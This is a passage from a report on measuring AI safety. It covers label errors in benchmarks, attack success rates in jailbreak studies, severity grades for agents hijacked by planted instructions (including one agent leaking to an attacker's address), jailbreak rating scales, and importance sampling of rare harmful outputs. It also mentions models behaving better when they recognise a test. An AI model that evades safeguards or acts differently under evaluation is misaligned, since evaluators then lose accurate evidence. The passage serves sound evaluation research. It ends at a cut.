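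Their results only partly support the idea that harder items have worse labels. In RM-Bench, which tests whether models can pick the better of two responses, they flagged 15% of the easy chat items and 32% of the hard ones. But among the safety items, they flagged 6% of the easy ones and 5% of the hard ones. In a set of mathematics questions, the rate was below 1% at every difficulty level. The hard chat items pair a short response labelled as better with a detailed one containing planted errors, and models may reasonably prefer the detailed response if the errors are minor. How a benchmark is built seems to affect the quality of its labels at least as much as its difficulty does.

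Models like H may also exist. Skywork-Reward V2, a model trained to judge responses, agreed with 78% of the flagged labels on preference benchmarks, compared with 38% for similar models. It may have seen the labels in training, or its developers may have tuned it too closely to the benchmarks. Land and Bikel can't tell which, because the training data is not public.

### When experts disagree

Unlike a mislabeled case, an ambiguous case may have no right answer. Suppose ten doctors review a patient with asthma. Six would send him to the emergency department now, and four would have him see a doctor within 24–48 hours. A model advises waiting, and an evaluator has to grade its answer.

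Under a majority label, the answer counts as wrong. This method is simple, but small panels give unreliable majorities. If 60% of all doctors favour the emergency department, a random panel of three has a 35% chance of producing the opposite majority. A panel of nine still has a 27% chance.

With adjudication, the doctors discuss the case or a senior colleague decides. This works well if somebody has misread the notes. It helps less if the doctors have different standards, as with the asthma patient in the ChatGPT Health study, because the verdict then depends on who decides.

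Evaluators can also score the model against the spread of opinion. If the model gives a probability that this is an emergency, the evaluator can average its Brier scores against each doctor's answer. A probability of 0.6 gets the best possible average, 0.24, while a probability of 1 gets 0.40. If the model gives only a recommendation, the evaluator can give it credit equal to the share of doctors who agree, which is 0.4 for advising the patient to wait.

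This preserves the disagreement, but a share of votes isn't a probability of harm, since four doctors could all rely on the same outdated guideline. Partial credit also ignores severity. With a cost ratio of 0.1, the patient should go to hospital even if an emergency is fairly unlikely, so doctors who are unsure about the diagnosis could still agree on what to do. However, their recommendations may already allow for the danger of waiting, in which case applying the cost ratio to them would count that danger twice. It is better to ask experts separately how likely harm is and what they would do.

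The evaluator could also exclude disputed items. The remaining labels should be cleaner, but the test becomes easier, much as Covid antibody tests looked better without the unclear samples. Exclusion also doesn't guarantee correct labels. One part of the benchmark RewardBench 2 keeps an item only if two language-model judges agree on it, but Land and Bikel still flagged 10% of those items. They also flagged 4% of GPQA Diamond, a set of science questions that two independent experts had to answer correctly, though that is only 6 of 165 items.

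Experts can agree even on difficult cases. When several trained annotators checked the same AgentBoundary families, they gave the same answers 92% to 99.5% of the time, depending on the question. They had written criteria and could see whether a task was authorised. If experts still disagree when they have clear criteria and all the facts, an evaluator can score the models under each view. If a model's lead disappears under one reasonable view, it is too weak to decide which model to release.

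### When raters lack the facts

Raters may also disagree about an answer because they have different users in mind. *Safe for Whom?* (a separate study from *Safety for Whom?*) tested how much this matters for advice on health and money. Professionals in those fields wrote profiles of imaginary users with low, medium or high vulnerability, based on factors such as debt, illness and isolation. The researchers then asked GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro general questions that any of these users might ask.

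OpenAI's language model o3 scored each answer for safety from 1 to 7, with and without the user's profile. Without a profile, the answers typically scored 5, or "safe". When the profile showed that the user was highly vulnerable, the same answers scored 3, or "somewhat unsafe". For users with low vulnerability, they scored 5 or 6, so adding a profile didn't in itself lower the scores. If one user in ten were highly vulnerable and answers to everyone else scored 5, the average would still be 4.8.

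Raters need to know more about the user than a question typically reveals, even when the user mentions some of their circumstances. The researchers added up to five facts from the profile to each question, chosen either because users said they would mention them or because professionals considered them important. The two lists were nearly the same. With the extra facts, the score for highly vulnerable users rose from 3 to almost 4, but it was still about a point lower than the score from a rater without the profile.

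Nobody checked o3's scores against those of human experts, so the direction of the effect is more trustworthy than its size. The study also used only three profiles for each level of vulnerability on each topic, and these aren't a representative sample of users. *Is Safety Standard Same for Everyone?* (2025) extends the idea with a benchmark in which the right response depends on the user's profile, and tests 18 models on it.

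## How should red-team findings be weighted?

Unlike benchmark designers, who fix their items in advance, red-teamers keep changing their attacks until one works. The number of failures they report therefore depends on how long they searched and who judged the results, as well as on how safe the system is.

### What the attack success rate averages over

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) point out in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that published attack success rates usually give the share of goals that attackers achieved, though the term sounds like the share of attempts that worked. A goal is one harmful thing the attacker wants, such as help with a phishing website. Suppose a red team has 100 goals and tries each one 50 times. If 60 of the 5,000 attempts work and together achieve 40 of the goals, the success rate is 1.2% by attempt and 40% by goal.

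The figure also depends on which goals the team chose, which judge decided what counts as success, and conditions such as the model's settings and the attacker's knowledge of its safeguards. If the team pools several attacks, the figure depends on the mix too. When nine attacks never work and a tenth works 90% of the time, the average is 9%, but an attacker who knows about the tenth will use that one. MLCommons (2026) warns that well-publicised kinds of jailbreak dominate test sets, which can make a model look more robust than it is.

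### When two rates can be compared

Chouldechova and colleagues set two conditions for comparing attack success rates. The two rates must estimate quantities worth comparing (conceptual coherence), and each must measure its quantity accurately (measurement validity).

Their main example fails the first condition. A study of Llama 2 13B reported that a new attack achieved 89% of its goals, compared with 31% for an established one. But the new attack generated 392 responses for each goal and submitted the most promising to the judge, while the established one generated a single response. If each try has a 1% chance of working, independently of the others, there is a 98% chance that at least one of 392 will work. So the new attack could have scored much higher even if it was no better on any single try.

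Chouldechova and colleagues then tested how well repetition alone works, without a jailbreak. In an earlier study, the smaller Llama 2 7B had complied with 31% of 160 plain requests on a single try, and the best of 17 jailbreaks had reached 88% with about 50 tries. Chouldechova and colleagues sampled 50 responses to each plain request and got a rate of 83%. They used a different judge and more random sampling than the earlier study, so the comparison is rough, but any new jailbreak should have to beat plain repetition.

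If users can retry freely, the operator needs to know how often attacks succeed within 100 attempts. If the operator bans accounts after a few suspicious requests, the success rate within three attempts may be more relevant. Either rate is useful for comparing two systems, as long as both are tested with the same number of attempts.

The second condition fails when the requests aren't harmful. The 160 requests included one for tips on using adult dating apps. Ten others were about politics. Chouldechova and colleagues judged that answering would clearly break OpenAI's policy for one of those ten, might break it for seven and would not break it for two.

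It also fails when the judge makes different mistakes on different systems. If a system truly fails on a share α of goals, and the judge has a true positive rate TPR and a false positive rate FPR, the expected measured rate on single tries is

TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

Suppose two systems each fail on half the goals, and the judge is 80% accurate on both. If the judge's true and false positive rates are 76% and 16% on the first system but 90% and 30% on the second, the measured attack success rates will be 46% and 60%.

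Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as Attack Success?*, found a reversal of this kind. They applied eight automated judges to the same 1,040 responses from two Llama models:

| | Llama 2 | Llama 3 |
|---|---|---|
| One researcher's labels | 4.2% | 5.0% |
| HarmBench classifier | 4.4% | 1.9% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 3.5% | 7.7% |

The HarmBench classifier missed many responses to requests for misinformation, while OpenAI's tool flagged refusals that mentioned bombs or weapons. Only the gap between the models under OpenAI's tool was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests, and the models scored within a percentage point of each other under the other six judges. Still, a paper that used one of the first two judges could have named the wrong model as safer. Wan and colleagues also reviewed 76 red-teaming papers and found that only five developed their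 own definition of harm.

The gap can be far larger. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) tested an attack whose success rate was 96.0% when measured by a check for refusal phrases and 2.7% when measured by a language-model judge. They read 50 of the responses and found that 31 only restated the request.

Repetition makes judging errors worse, because every extra response gives the judge another chance to flag something harmless. For *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), people checked 6,642 responses that an automated judge had flagged as harmful, many of them from attacks that generate large numbers of candidates. They considered only 1,437 of them harmful, or 22%. (The paper prints the percentages for harmful and harmless the wrong way round.)

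### Grading what an agent did

Even a valid success rate counts every success equally. In *Beyond Attack-Success Rate* (Owiredu-Ashley, 2026), a scale from July 2026 grades an AI agent's actions by whether they can be undone, whether they reach other people and whether they give somebody new access. A run's grade is the highest level it reaches:

| Level | What the agent did |
|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing harmful |
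| 1 | Tried something harmful, but a control blocked it |
| 2 | Did something reversible that affected only the user |
| 3 | Did something irreversible that affected only the user |
| 4 | Affected another person, an outside address or shared data |
| 5 | Gave somebody new access or powers |
| 6 | Completed a series of harmful actions of rising severity |

Owiredu-Ashley applied the scale to agents in a simulated office, where an attacker had planted instructions in the material the agents read. One defence removed dangerous tools from an agent based on GPT-4o mini. The benchmark's attack success rate fell from 40% to zero over 55 runs. But in one of those runs the agent contacted the attacker's outside address through a tool the defence had left in place, which is level 4 on the scale. The benchmark did not count this because it checked only for an email.

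One leak is enough to show that the zero was wrong, but not to estimate precisely how often the defence fails, because one case in 55 is consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 0.05% to 10%. The paper's log extract shows only the recipient and a title, so it doesn't establish how sensitive the leaked information was.

A second defence, which marks outside text so that the model can recognise it, lowered the benchmark's success rate from 48% to 40%. The grades were less encouraging:

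| | Level 0 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 | Level 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 15 | 4 | 30 | 0 | 1 |
| With the defence | 19 | 4 | 24 | 1 | 2 |

Whether the defence helped depends on how much worse each level is than the one below. If each level is k times as harmful as the one below, the defence reduces total harm when k is less than 2, makes no difference when k is 2, and increases harm when k is greater than 2. Owiredu-Ashley's scale only ranks the levels, so k is unknown. The sample is also too small to show whether the defence helped, since chance alone would often split four runs between the top two levels as unevenly as one and three.

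The order of the levels is debatable, since permanently deleting the only copy of a user's thesis is level 3, while telling an outsider about the user's lunch is level 4. *AURA-Eval* (2026) avoids this problem by rating several dimensions separately. Its rating for harm intensity distinguishes a leaked password from a scheduling error, and other ratings cover how many people or files an action affects and whether anyone can undo it.

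Language models may be able to do the grading. Three of them matched Owiredu-Ashley's rule-based grades in 86% to 97% of 188 runs, half of which were harmless. But all three graded every level 6 run, of which there were only three, as level 4, because they graded the worst single action and missed the escalation. *Judge Reliability Harness* (2026) found that judges that seemed stable on yes-or-no safety labels became much less reliable when they had to choose among several levels.

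### Grading a jailbreak

Evaluators should also grade a jailbreak by what it could let other people do. In July 2026 Anthropic published a draft scale for jailbreaks that unlock help with cyberattacks. The scale adds up scores for how far a jailbreak takes attackers beyond their existing tools, how many kinds of task it works on, how easily they can turn it into an attack and how easily they can find it. The total gives a level from 0 to 4, and each level is meant to be several times as serious as the last. Evaluators may raise the level if the formula seems to understate the danger, but they may not lower it.

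Under this scale, the same model behaviour can get different grades at different times. If a jailbroken model had found the Log4Shell software flaw in December 2021, before any other tool could, that would have been serious. Finding it today scores 0, since every scanner detects it.

0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation*, the scoring guide for a programme that pays people to report jailbreaks, uses fixed weights instead. Breadth across developers and models counts for 40% of the score, flexibility across subjects for 30% and the danger of the outputs for 30%. By this formula alone, a jailbreak with harmless outputs could score 7 out of 10. Anthropic's scale prevents that by giving a score of 0 if the attacker gains nothing new. Ferreira (2026) reports in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* that in November the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, proposed a rating modelled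 on the standard severity score for software flaws.

### What a clean result proves

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, July 2026) calculates how much a red-team exercise that finds nothing should change the odds that a model is unsafe. It uses a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the result if the model is unsafe divided by its probability if the model is acceptably safe. Multiplying the earlier odds by this ratio gives the new odds, so a ratio of 1 leaves them unchanged.

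Suppose an unsafe model fails on one request in 1,000 and an acceptable one on one in 2,000. For a clean result on 520 requests, the size of a widely used test set, the ratio is

(0.999/0.9995)⁵²⁰ = 0.77

Someone who considered the two rates equally likely before the test would lower the probability of the higher one only from 50% to 44%. The table shows the same calculation for other pairs of rates:

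| Failure rates compared | Probability of the higher rate after no failures | After exactly one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1% and 0.5% | 7% | 13% |
| 0.1% and 0.05% | 44% | 61% |
| 0.01% and 0.005% | 49% | 66% |

In the bottom two rows, one failure moves belief further than a clean result does. The two move belief equally when the higher rate is about 0.69 divided by the number of requests, or 1.33 in 1,000 for this test. Above that rate, the clean result moves belief further. In the top row, even a single failure is reassuring, because a model that fails 1% of the time would fail about five times in 520 requests.

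These figures depend on the alternative used for comparison. If the alternative were a model that never fails, the clean result would have a ratio of 0.59 in the middle row, and one genuine failure would rule out that alternative. Whatever the alternative, an evaluator who sees no failures in 520 independent requests can be 95% confident that the failure rate on requests like these is below 0.57%.

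Kaur decides how much evidence is enough by comparing how bad each error would be. If releasing an unsafe model is 100 times as bad as delaying a safe one, and the odds start even, the ratio has to fall to 0.01. That takes 915 clean results at the rates in the top row, 9,204 at those in the middle row and 92,097 at those in the bottom row, so rare failures need other methods of estimation.

All these numbers assume that the trials are independent. Test sets often contain many versions of the same request, and a model that refuses one version will probably refuse the rest. A standard correction divides the number of requests by

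1 + (m − 1)ρ

where m is the number of versions in each group and ρ is the correlation between results within a group. With 25 versions and a correlation of 0.1, 520 requests are worth about 153, and the ratio of 0.77 rises to about 0.93.

Red-teamers who adapt create a bigger problem. If an expert sends 100 prompts and bases each one on the last response, Kaur counts this as one trial, because a second trial would need a different person or a fresh random start. A model that recognises the test and behaves better than usual also undermines the calculation, since its good behaviour is weak evidence of what it would do elsewhere.

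### Attacks that work on every model

A high success rate doesn't make an attack a good test. Suppose a red-team campaign breaks 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones. If it fails against a new model, the likelihood ratio of unsafe to acceptable is 0.1/0.9, or 0.11, which is strong evidence of safety from a single campaign. If it succeeds, the ratio is 9.

Suppose another campaign breaks 90% of both kinds of model. The ratio is 1 whether the campaign succeeds or fails, so the result doesn't help the team tell which kind of model it is testing. Both campaigns have the same success rate on unsafe models, so a report that gave only that figure would make them look equally informative.

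To weigh a red-team result, an evaluator has to try the same procedure on a model known to be unsafe and on one known to be acceptable. Kaur writes that laboratories routinely build models known to be unsafe but almost never report how often their attacks succeed on them. A model known to be acceptable is harder to obtain, because somebody has to establish that it is acceptable without relying on the attack being tested.

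### From red-team effort to expected damage

A likelihood ratio shows how much to trust a model, but not how much harm it would do. Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025) try to estimate that harm in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Theirs concerns a hypothetical AI assistant that could help a novice cause large-scale harm.

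Each member of the red team tries to get a set of harmful requests answered. The developer records the time each additional answer takes, rather than a success rate. If the safeguards would have banned a member's account, the developer adds the time it would take to get around the ban.

The method treats this time as a delay. A novice who would have made r requests in a certain number of days without safeguards now needs those days plus the time to get r requests past the safeguards. Some people will give up first. The expected damage per year is

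damage = attempts per year × damage per success × average chance of success

where the average covers people who persist for different lengths of time. Subtracting the damage expected if nobody had the assistant gives the assistant's own contribution. (The paper's formula for damage without the assistant uses the unprotected assistant's chance of success, evidently a misprint.)

In a made-up example, novices make 20 attempts a year, and each success does $100 million of damage. Half of them give up after 60 days and half after 120. They need one answer a day, and the red team found that getting each answer past the safeguards takes one extra day. A novice therefore gets only as far in 120 days as they would have in 60 days without safeguards.

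| | Chance of success after 60 days | After 120 days | Expected damage per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 0.1% | 0.2% | $3 million |
| Assistant without safeguards | 1% | 4% | $50 million |
| Assistant with safeguards | 0.3% | 1% | $13 million |

The assistant adds $47 million of expected damage a year without safeguards and $10 million with them. A developer can compare the $10 million figure with a limit set in advance, and update that estimate as the red team finds faster ways to bypass the safeguards.

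But the red team measured only the extra day per answer. Experts have to guess the number of attempts, the damage from each success, how long people persist and how often they would succeed without the assistant. Tests of the model's abilities help estimate the remaining inputs, but those estimates also require judgement. If there were actually 200 attempts a year, every damage figure in the table would be ten times as high, however carefully the red team worked.

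The method also assumes that attempts are independent and that the assistant affects risk only by changing how long an attempt takes. A published jailbreak would break the first assumption, because one person's discovery would speed up everyone else's attempts. Clymer and colleagues simulate a jailbreak that suddenly appears and defeats all the safeguards. In their simulation, risk takes three months to pass the limit, so a developer who responds within one month stays below it. The three-month figure follows from the example's inputs, and the researchers call their method a toy model with highly uncertain parameters.

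It still helps show which guesses matter. As with a cost ratio, experts need a precise estimate of the number of attempts only if the plausible values fall on both sides of the limit.

### Finding flaws or measuring rates

Chouldechova and colleagues don't think all red-teaming should produce numbers. Red-teaming can serve as an "existence proof", since one harmful response shows that a model can produce it, even if nobody knows how often it does. Red-teamers look where they expect trouble, so the number of flaws they find isn't an estimate of what users will experience. Developers can fix a flaw without knowing its frequency.

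After red-teamers list a model's flaws, someone still has to decide whether there are too many to release it. CNAS's *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026) describes how much a single finding can matter. In June 2026, US officials heard that researchers at Amazon and other companies had jailbroken Claude Fable 5 and apparently obtained information useful for cyberattacks. When Anthropic did not immediately fix the problem and disable access, the Commerce Department barred all foreign nationals from using the model, and Anthropic withdrew it from the public.

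Developers often describe overall risk in words instead of numbers. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) uses headings that describe particular risks as "low" or "very unlikely". According to SC Media's *Anthropic details new AI model, raises risk assessment for internal system tampering* (2026), the company raised one risk from "very low" to "low" after its models carried out cyberattacks during internal tests. The change shows that real incidents affected the assessment, but a reader can't tell whether the estimated risk doubled or rose a hundredfold.

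The weight of a red-team finding should depend on how it is used. A severe flaw that others can reproduce deserves a response even if it took 10,000 attempts to find, because attackers can reuse it once they know it. Scoring it as a fraction of attempts would make it look less serious the harder the team had searched. A success rate should inform a release decision only if evaluators fixed the goals, the number of attempts and the judge beforehand, and checked the judge for errors on each system.

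If determined attackers can eventually break every model, a successful jailbreak doesn't distinguish strong safeguards from weak ones, but the cost of finding it might. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research group FAR.AI, estimated what an attacker would have to spend to reliably get help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks from four leading models. The costs differed by a factor of more than 100. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol that cost less than an estimated $14,000.

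## How can rare failures be oversampled without misstating their frequency?

Kaur calculates that distinguishing a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 from half that rate can take more than 90,000 tests without a failure. Evaluators can find failures with far fewer tests if they concentrate on the requests most likely to cause them. The failure rate in testing then overstates the rate in real use, but evaluators can correct for this if they know how much they oversampled each kind of request.

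### Correcting for the sample

Suppose sensitive requests, such as questions about poisons, make up 1% of a chatbot's traffic. An evaluator tests 5,000 sensitive requests and 5,000 ordinary ones. In this method, called stratified sampling, the evaluator divides the cases into groups and chooses how many to test from each. The chatbot fails on 200 of the sensitive requests (4%) and one of the ordinary ones (0.02%).

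The raw failure rate is 201 in 10,000, or about 2%. The rate in real traffic is much lower:

0.01 × 4% + 0.99 × 0.02% ≈ 0.06%

The same correction works when every request has its own chance of being in the test. Let p(x) be the share of real traffic made up by request x, q(x) its share of the test, and h(x) 1 if the system fails on it and 0 if not. Multiplying and dividing by q(x) leaves the true failure rate unchanged:

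Σ p(x) × h(x) = Σ q(x) × [p(x)/q(x)] × h(x)

The right-hand side is an average over requests drawn as the test draws them, with each failure multiplied by w = p(x)/q(x). This factor is the importance weight. With n test requests, the estimate is therefore

failure rate = (1/n) × Σ wᵢhᵢ

| | Share of traffic | Share of test | Importance weight | Failures | Weighted failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
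| Sensitive | 1% | 50% | 0.02 | 200 | 4.00 |
| Ordinary | 99% | 50% | 1.98 | 1 | 1.98 |

The weighted failures add up to 5.98, and dividing by 10,000 gives 0.06% again. *Agent Skills in the Wild* (2026), a security study of add-ons for AI agents, used weights of this kind. Add-ons with scripts made up 40% of its sample but only 11.5% of the population, so the study gave each of them a weight of 0.29 and each add-on without scripts a weight of 1.48.

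### Adding severity

A sensitive failure has an importance weight of only 0.02 because the evaluator tested sensitive requests 50 times as often as they occur. The weight has nothing to do with how much the failure matters. Severity is a separate factor, c:

harm per request = (1/n) × Σ wᵢcᵢhᵢ

Sensitive requests account for about two-thirds of the failures in real traffic, but if a sensitive failure is 50 times as harmful as an ordinary one, they account for 99% of the harm.

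Keeping the raw 2% would give sensitive failures extra weight, which they may deserve, but the amount would depend only on the design of the test. A sensitive failure would count as 99 times as harmful as an ordinary one. With 2,000 sensitive requests and 8,000 ordinary ones, the ratio would have been about 25.

Engineers testing self-driving cars have weighted results by both likelihood and severity. The United States had about one fatal crash for every 99 million miles driven in 2013, so ordinary road tests would take far too long. In *Accelerated Evaluation of Automated Vehicles Safety in Lane Change Scenarios*, Zhao, Lam and colleagues (2016) simulated other cars cutting in front of a self-driving one. They based their model on 173,692 real lane changes in which the gap between the cars was closing, then made dangerous ones more common. To correct for this, they gave each simulated result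 an importance weight. To estimate injuries, they multiplied that weight by the probability that a crash at that speed would injure somebody.

They report that 1,000 simulated miles were equivalent to 2 to 20 million miles of ordinary driving. Much of the reduction came from skipping the uneventful miles between lane changes. For close encounters between cars, oversampling cut the number of simulated lane changes from 5,900 to 364, a factor of 16, while the total reduction was a factor of nearly 2,800.

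### Large weights and noisy estimates

In the chatbot example, a third of the estimated failure rate comes from a single failure on an ordinary request. If the true failure rate for ordinary requests is 0.02%, there is a 37% chance that a sample of 5,000 contains no failures, which would lower the overall estimate to 0.04%. There is a 26% chance that it contains two or more, which would raise the estimate to at least 0.08%. Chance variation in failures on sensitive requests matters much less, since 14 more or fewer would change the estimate by less than 0.003 percentage points.

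The estimate has a standard error of 0.020 percentage points, only slightly smaller than the 0.024 from 10,000 random requests. The evaluator tested too many sensitive requests to get the most precise estimate. Precision is highest when the number of requests tested from each group is proportional to the group's share of traffic times the standard deviation of its results, which is √(r(1 − r)) for a failure rate r. Here that means testing about 1,200 sensitive requests and 8,800 ordinary ones, which reduces the standard error to 0.016.

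To estimate harm instead, the evaluator would also multiply each failure by its severity. If sensitive failures are 50 times as harmful, the best split is about 8,750 sensitive requests and 1,250 ordinary ones. Severity can therefore guide which requests to test, as long as the importance weights correct for that choice.

Pinterest uses importance weights every day to estimate the share of views that go to posts breaking its rules. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, explain that a post's chance of selection depends on its views and a risk score from another model. They add a small constant to the score so that no post has a zero chance. They check for uneven weights with the effective sample size:

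(Σ wᵢ)²/Σ wᵢ²

The effective sample size equals the number of cases when all the weights are the same. The formula ignores where failures occur, so it understates the precision of the chatbot test. It gives about 5,100, around half the number of cases, but the test was as precise as about 15,000 random requests. Dobi and colleagues therefore also track how many violations each sample contains.

When violations are rare, a judge's wrong flags can outnumber its correct ones, as false alarms do for a monitor. Importance weights can increase the resulting error. In the chatbot test, wrongly flagging five of the 5,000 ordinary requests would raise the estimated failure rate from 0.06% to 0.16%, while five wrong flags on sensitive requests would barely change it.

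### Asking the same question repeatedly

A language model's answers vary, so it may refuse a request once and give a harmful answer on a later try. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) sent 313 harmful requests, without jailbreaks, to five open-weight models. They compared a single answer, made by always choosing the most likely next word, with 10,000 randomly sampled answers. The table shows the share of requests that got a harmful answer.

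| | Single answer | At least one of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Llama-3.1-8B at first gave harmful answers to fewer requests than Qwen2.5-7B, but after 1,000 tries at each request, it had given harmful answers to more of them.

A request counts toward the 74% if even one of its 10,000 answers is harmful, so the figure doesn't show that Llama usually complies. Repeated sampling also magnifies the automated judge's errors, as it does in jailbreak tests. If the judge wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, it would flag at least one answer to 63% of the requests on which a model never failed.

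In February 2026, Broadwater, in *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, tested four models on 90 prompts, with 100 answers to each at the least random setting. The difference between two of the models depended heavily on what counted as a failure:

| Counted as failures | Gemma 3N E4B | GPT-OSS-20B | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers | 5.4% | 1.3% | 4.2 |
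| Also other failures to refuse | 19.5% | 1.7% | 11.4 |
| Also gibberish | 19.5% | 7.8% | 2.5 |

Repeating a prompt helps show how often it fails. Broadwater argues that one to three answers per prompt can hide differences in reliability, and reports that estimates settle after 20 to 50 answers. According to *The Instability of Safety* (2025), testing each prompt only once misclassifies 7.6% of prompts.

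But repeating prompts is an inefficient way to estimate the average failure rate over all prompts. One random answer per prompt already gives an unbiased estimate, and new prompts usually add more information than repeats of old ones. If answers to the same prompt had a correlation of 0.5, Broadwater's 9,000 answers per model would give about as much information as 180 independent ones. Fifty repeats are also too few to detect rare failures reliably, since a prompt that fails 1% of the time has a 61% chance of passing all 50.

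### Sampling from a more failure-prone model

To avoid collecting 10,000 answers per request, Angell and colleagues sample from a more failure-prone version of the model. They correct for this by assigning each answer an importance weight, which is the probability that the original model would give that answer divided by the probability that the failure-prone version would.

Suppose the original model gives a harmful answer once in 100,000 tries and the failure-prone version once in 50, with the same ratio for every harmful answer. Each harmful answer then has a weight of 1/2,000. A thousand samples from the failure-prone version would contain about 20 harmful answers, and the estimate would be

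20 × (1/2,000)/1,000 = 1 in 100,000

A thousand samples from the original model would almost certainly contain none.

Angell and colleagues report that their estimates matched those from direct sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. They could estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 answers. However, they compared the two methods only on requests for which direct sampling had found at least one harmful answer in 10,000. Their smallest estimates, such as 5 in a trillion, are far too small to check by direct sampling. The method also requires access to the model's weights, so outside evaluators can't use it on a closed model.

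An accurate estimate for one wording of a request may not apply to another. Angell and colleagues had a language model reword each request 25 times. For a question about spreading xenophobia, Qwen2.5-7B's estimated probability of giving a harmful answer was 0.02% with the original wording and 45% with the worst rewording.

Importance sampling can also miss failures entirely. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, tested ways of estimating how often small models would produce a particular word or word fragment. The true probabilities ranged from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in a billion. Methods that searched for inputs that produced the word often found none, and so gave an estimate of zero.

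Of the other methods, Parulekar and Liu's own generally did best when underestimates and overestimates were about equally bad. An older method that tended to overestimate could do better when underestimates were much worse, so an evaluator screening for catastrophic failures might reasonably prefer it.

### Extrapolating to more requests

An evaluator may test 1,000 requests before a system receives millions, so the riskiest real request is probably riskier than any in the test. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, try to predict how much riskier. For each request, they measure the probability p that the model shows the unwanted behaviour, which is informative even if it never does so during the test. They then convert p to a score:

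ψ = −ln(−ln p)

One method plots each of the ten highest scores against the logarithm of the share of requests that score at least as high. It then fits a straight line to these points and extends it to rarer requests.

A straight line means that every tenfold increase in the number of requests shrinks the exponent of the highest p by the same proportion. Suppose the riskiest of 100 requests has a p of 10⁻⁸ and the riskiest of 1,000 has a p of 10⁻⁴. The exponent has halved, so the forecast is 10⁻² for 10,000 requests and 10⁻¹, or 10%, for 100,000. If the exponent shrank by 40% rather than half at each of the last two steps, the highest p among 100,000 requests would be 3.6%.

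The forecast assumes that the line stays straight well beyond the data, although Zhou's results show that the shape of a tail is hard to estimate. It also assumes that later requests come from the same mix as those in the test.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on computer-generated requests about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 requests to forecast the highest risk among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten. Across all their settings, 72% were that close and 34% were too low. The average error was a factor of about 50, so the forecasts that missed by more than a factor of ten must have been off by a factor of more than 1,000 on average.

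Most of these tests measured the probability of one fixed sentence, not of any useful answer. In a smaller test with full answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku, the method correctly predicted 75% of the time whether the riskiest request would succeed in more than half of attempts.

Angell and colleagues forecast accurately from their own estimates, but their test was easier. They split 7,725 reworded requests at random into a part to forecast from and a part to forecast, so nearly every original request had rewordings in both. The second part was also only about twice as large as the first.

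Forecasting was harder with real prompts. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) applied the method of Jones and colleagues to WildChat prompts marked as toxic, and measured the probability that a model's reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast of the highest such probability was too low for all 11 models.

One possible reason is that the riskiest prompts differ in kind from the rest. If one prompt in 100 million is of that kind, a test of a million prompts will probably contain none, while ten billion real prompts will contain about 100. A line fitted to the other prompts gives no information about these rare ones. Schwarzer and Niekum propose training the model itself so that its highest risks are easier to forecast. In two artificial settings, this training reduced the squared error by factors of 14 to 60.

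### Failures that were never sampled

Importance weights have the same limit. If the test can't include a certain kind of request, q(x) is zero and p(x)/q(x) is undefined. Zhao and colleagues state that their method requires any crash that could happen on the road to also be possible in the test.

Suppose 0.1% of the chatbot's traffic is in a language the evaluator never tested, and the chatbot fails on half of those requests. These failures would raise the true failure rate from about 0.06% to 0.11%, but the estimate would stay at 0.06% however the evaluator weighted the results.

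Evaluators can underestimate the failure rate if they widen the definition of failure after a test. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) set up Angell and colleagues' method to find very toxic stories from a small model. Its estimate was within about 3% of the rate from direct sampling. When they lowered the cut-off for toxicity and reused the same samples, the estimate was 58% too low because the samples contained too few of the milder stories that now counted as toxic.

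Liu and colleagues propose sampling only from the original model. Their method repeatedly pauses to copy unfinished stories that look likely to become toxic, drops some of the others, and adjusts the weights. With the lower cut-off, three of its four versions gave estimates within about 2% of the true rate.

They also report that Angell and colleagues' method did worse than theirs on harmful requests. But in two of the three examples in their main results, their version of that method produced harmful answers less often than the original model did. Since it wasn't oversampling failures in those two examples, the comparisons are weak evidence about the method.

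An evaluator can reserve part of the test for a random sample of real traffic, which gives every kind of request some chance of appearing. If a given kind makes up one in a thousand requests, a sample of 3,000 has a 95% chance of including at least one. If it makes up one in a million, the same chance requires a sample of about three million.

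## Do tests built from hard cases predict behaviour after release?

Importance weights are hard to calculate for a challenge set, a test built from hard cases, when developers chose the cases because earlier models failed on them. Many of the safety figures in system cards, the reports that developers publish with new models, still come from such tests.

### What OpenAI publishes

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (August 2025) reported that recent models scored nearly perfectly on the company's standard test of requests for forbidden content, so the test could no longer show small changes in safety. OpenAI planned to replace it with longer, harder conversations based on real use. It built the new set around cases its existing models had not yet handled well.

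OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) gives these results for four models, as the share of responses judged safe:

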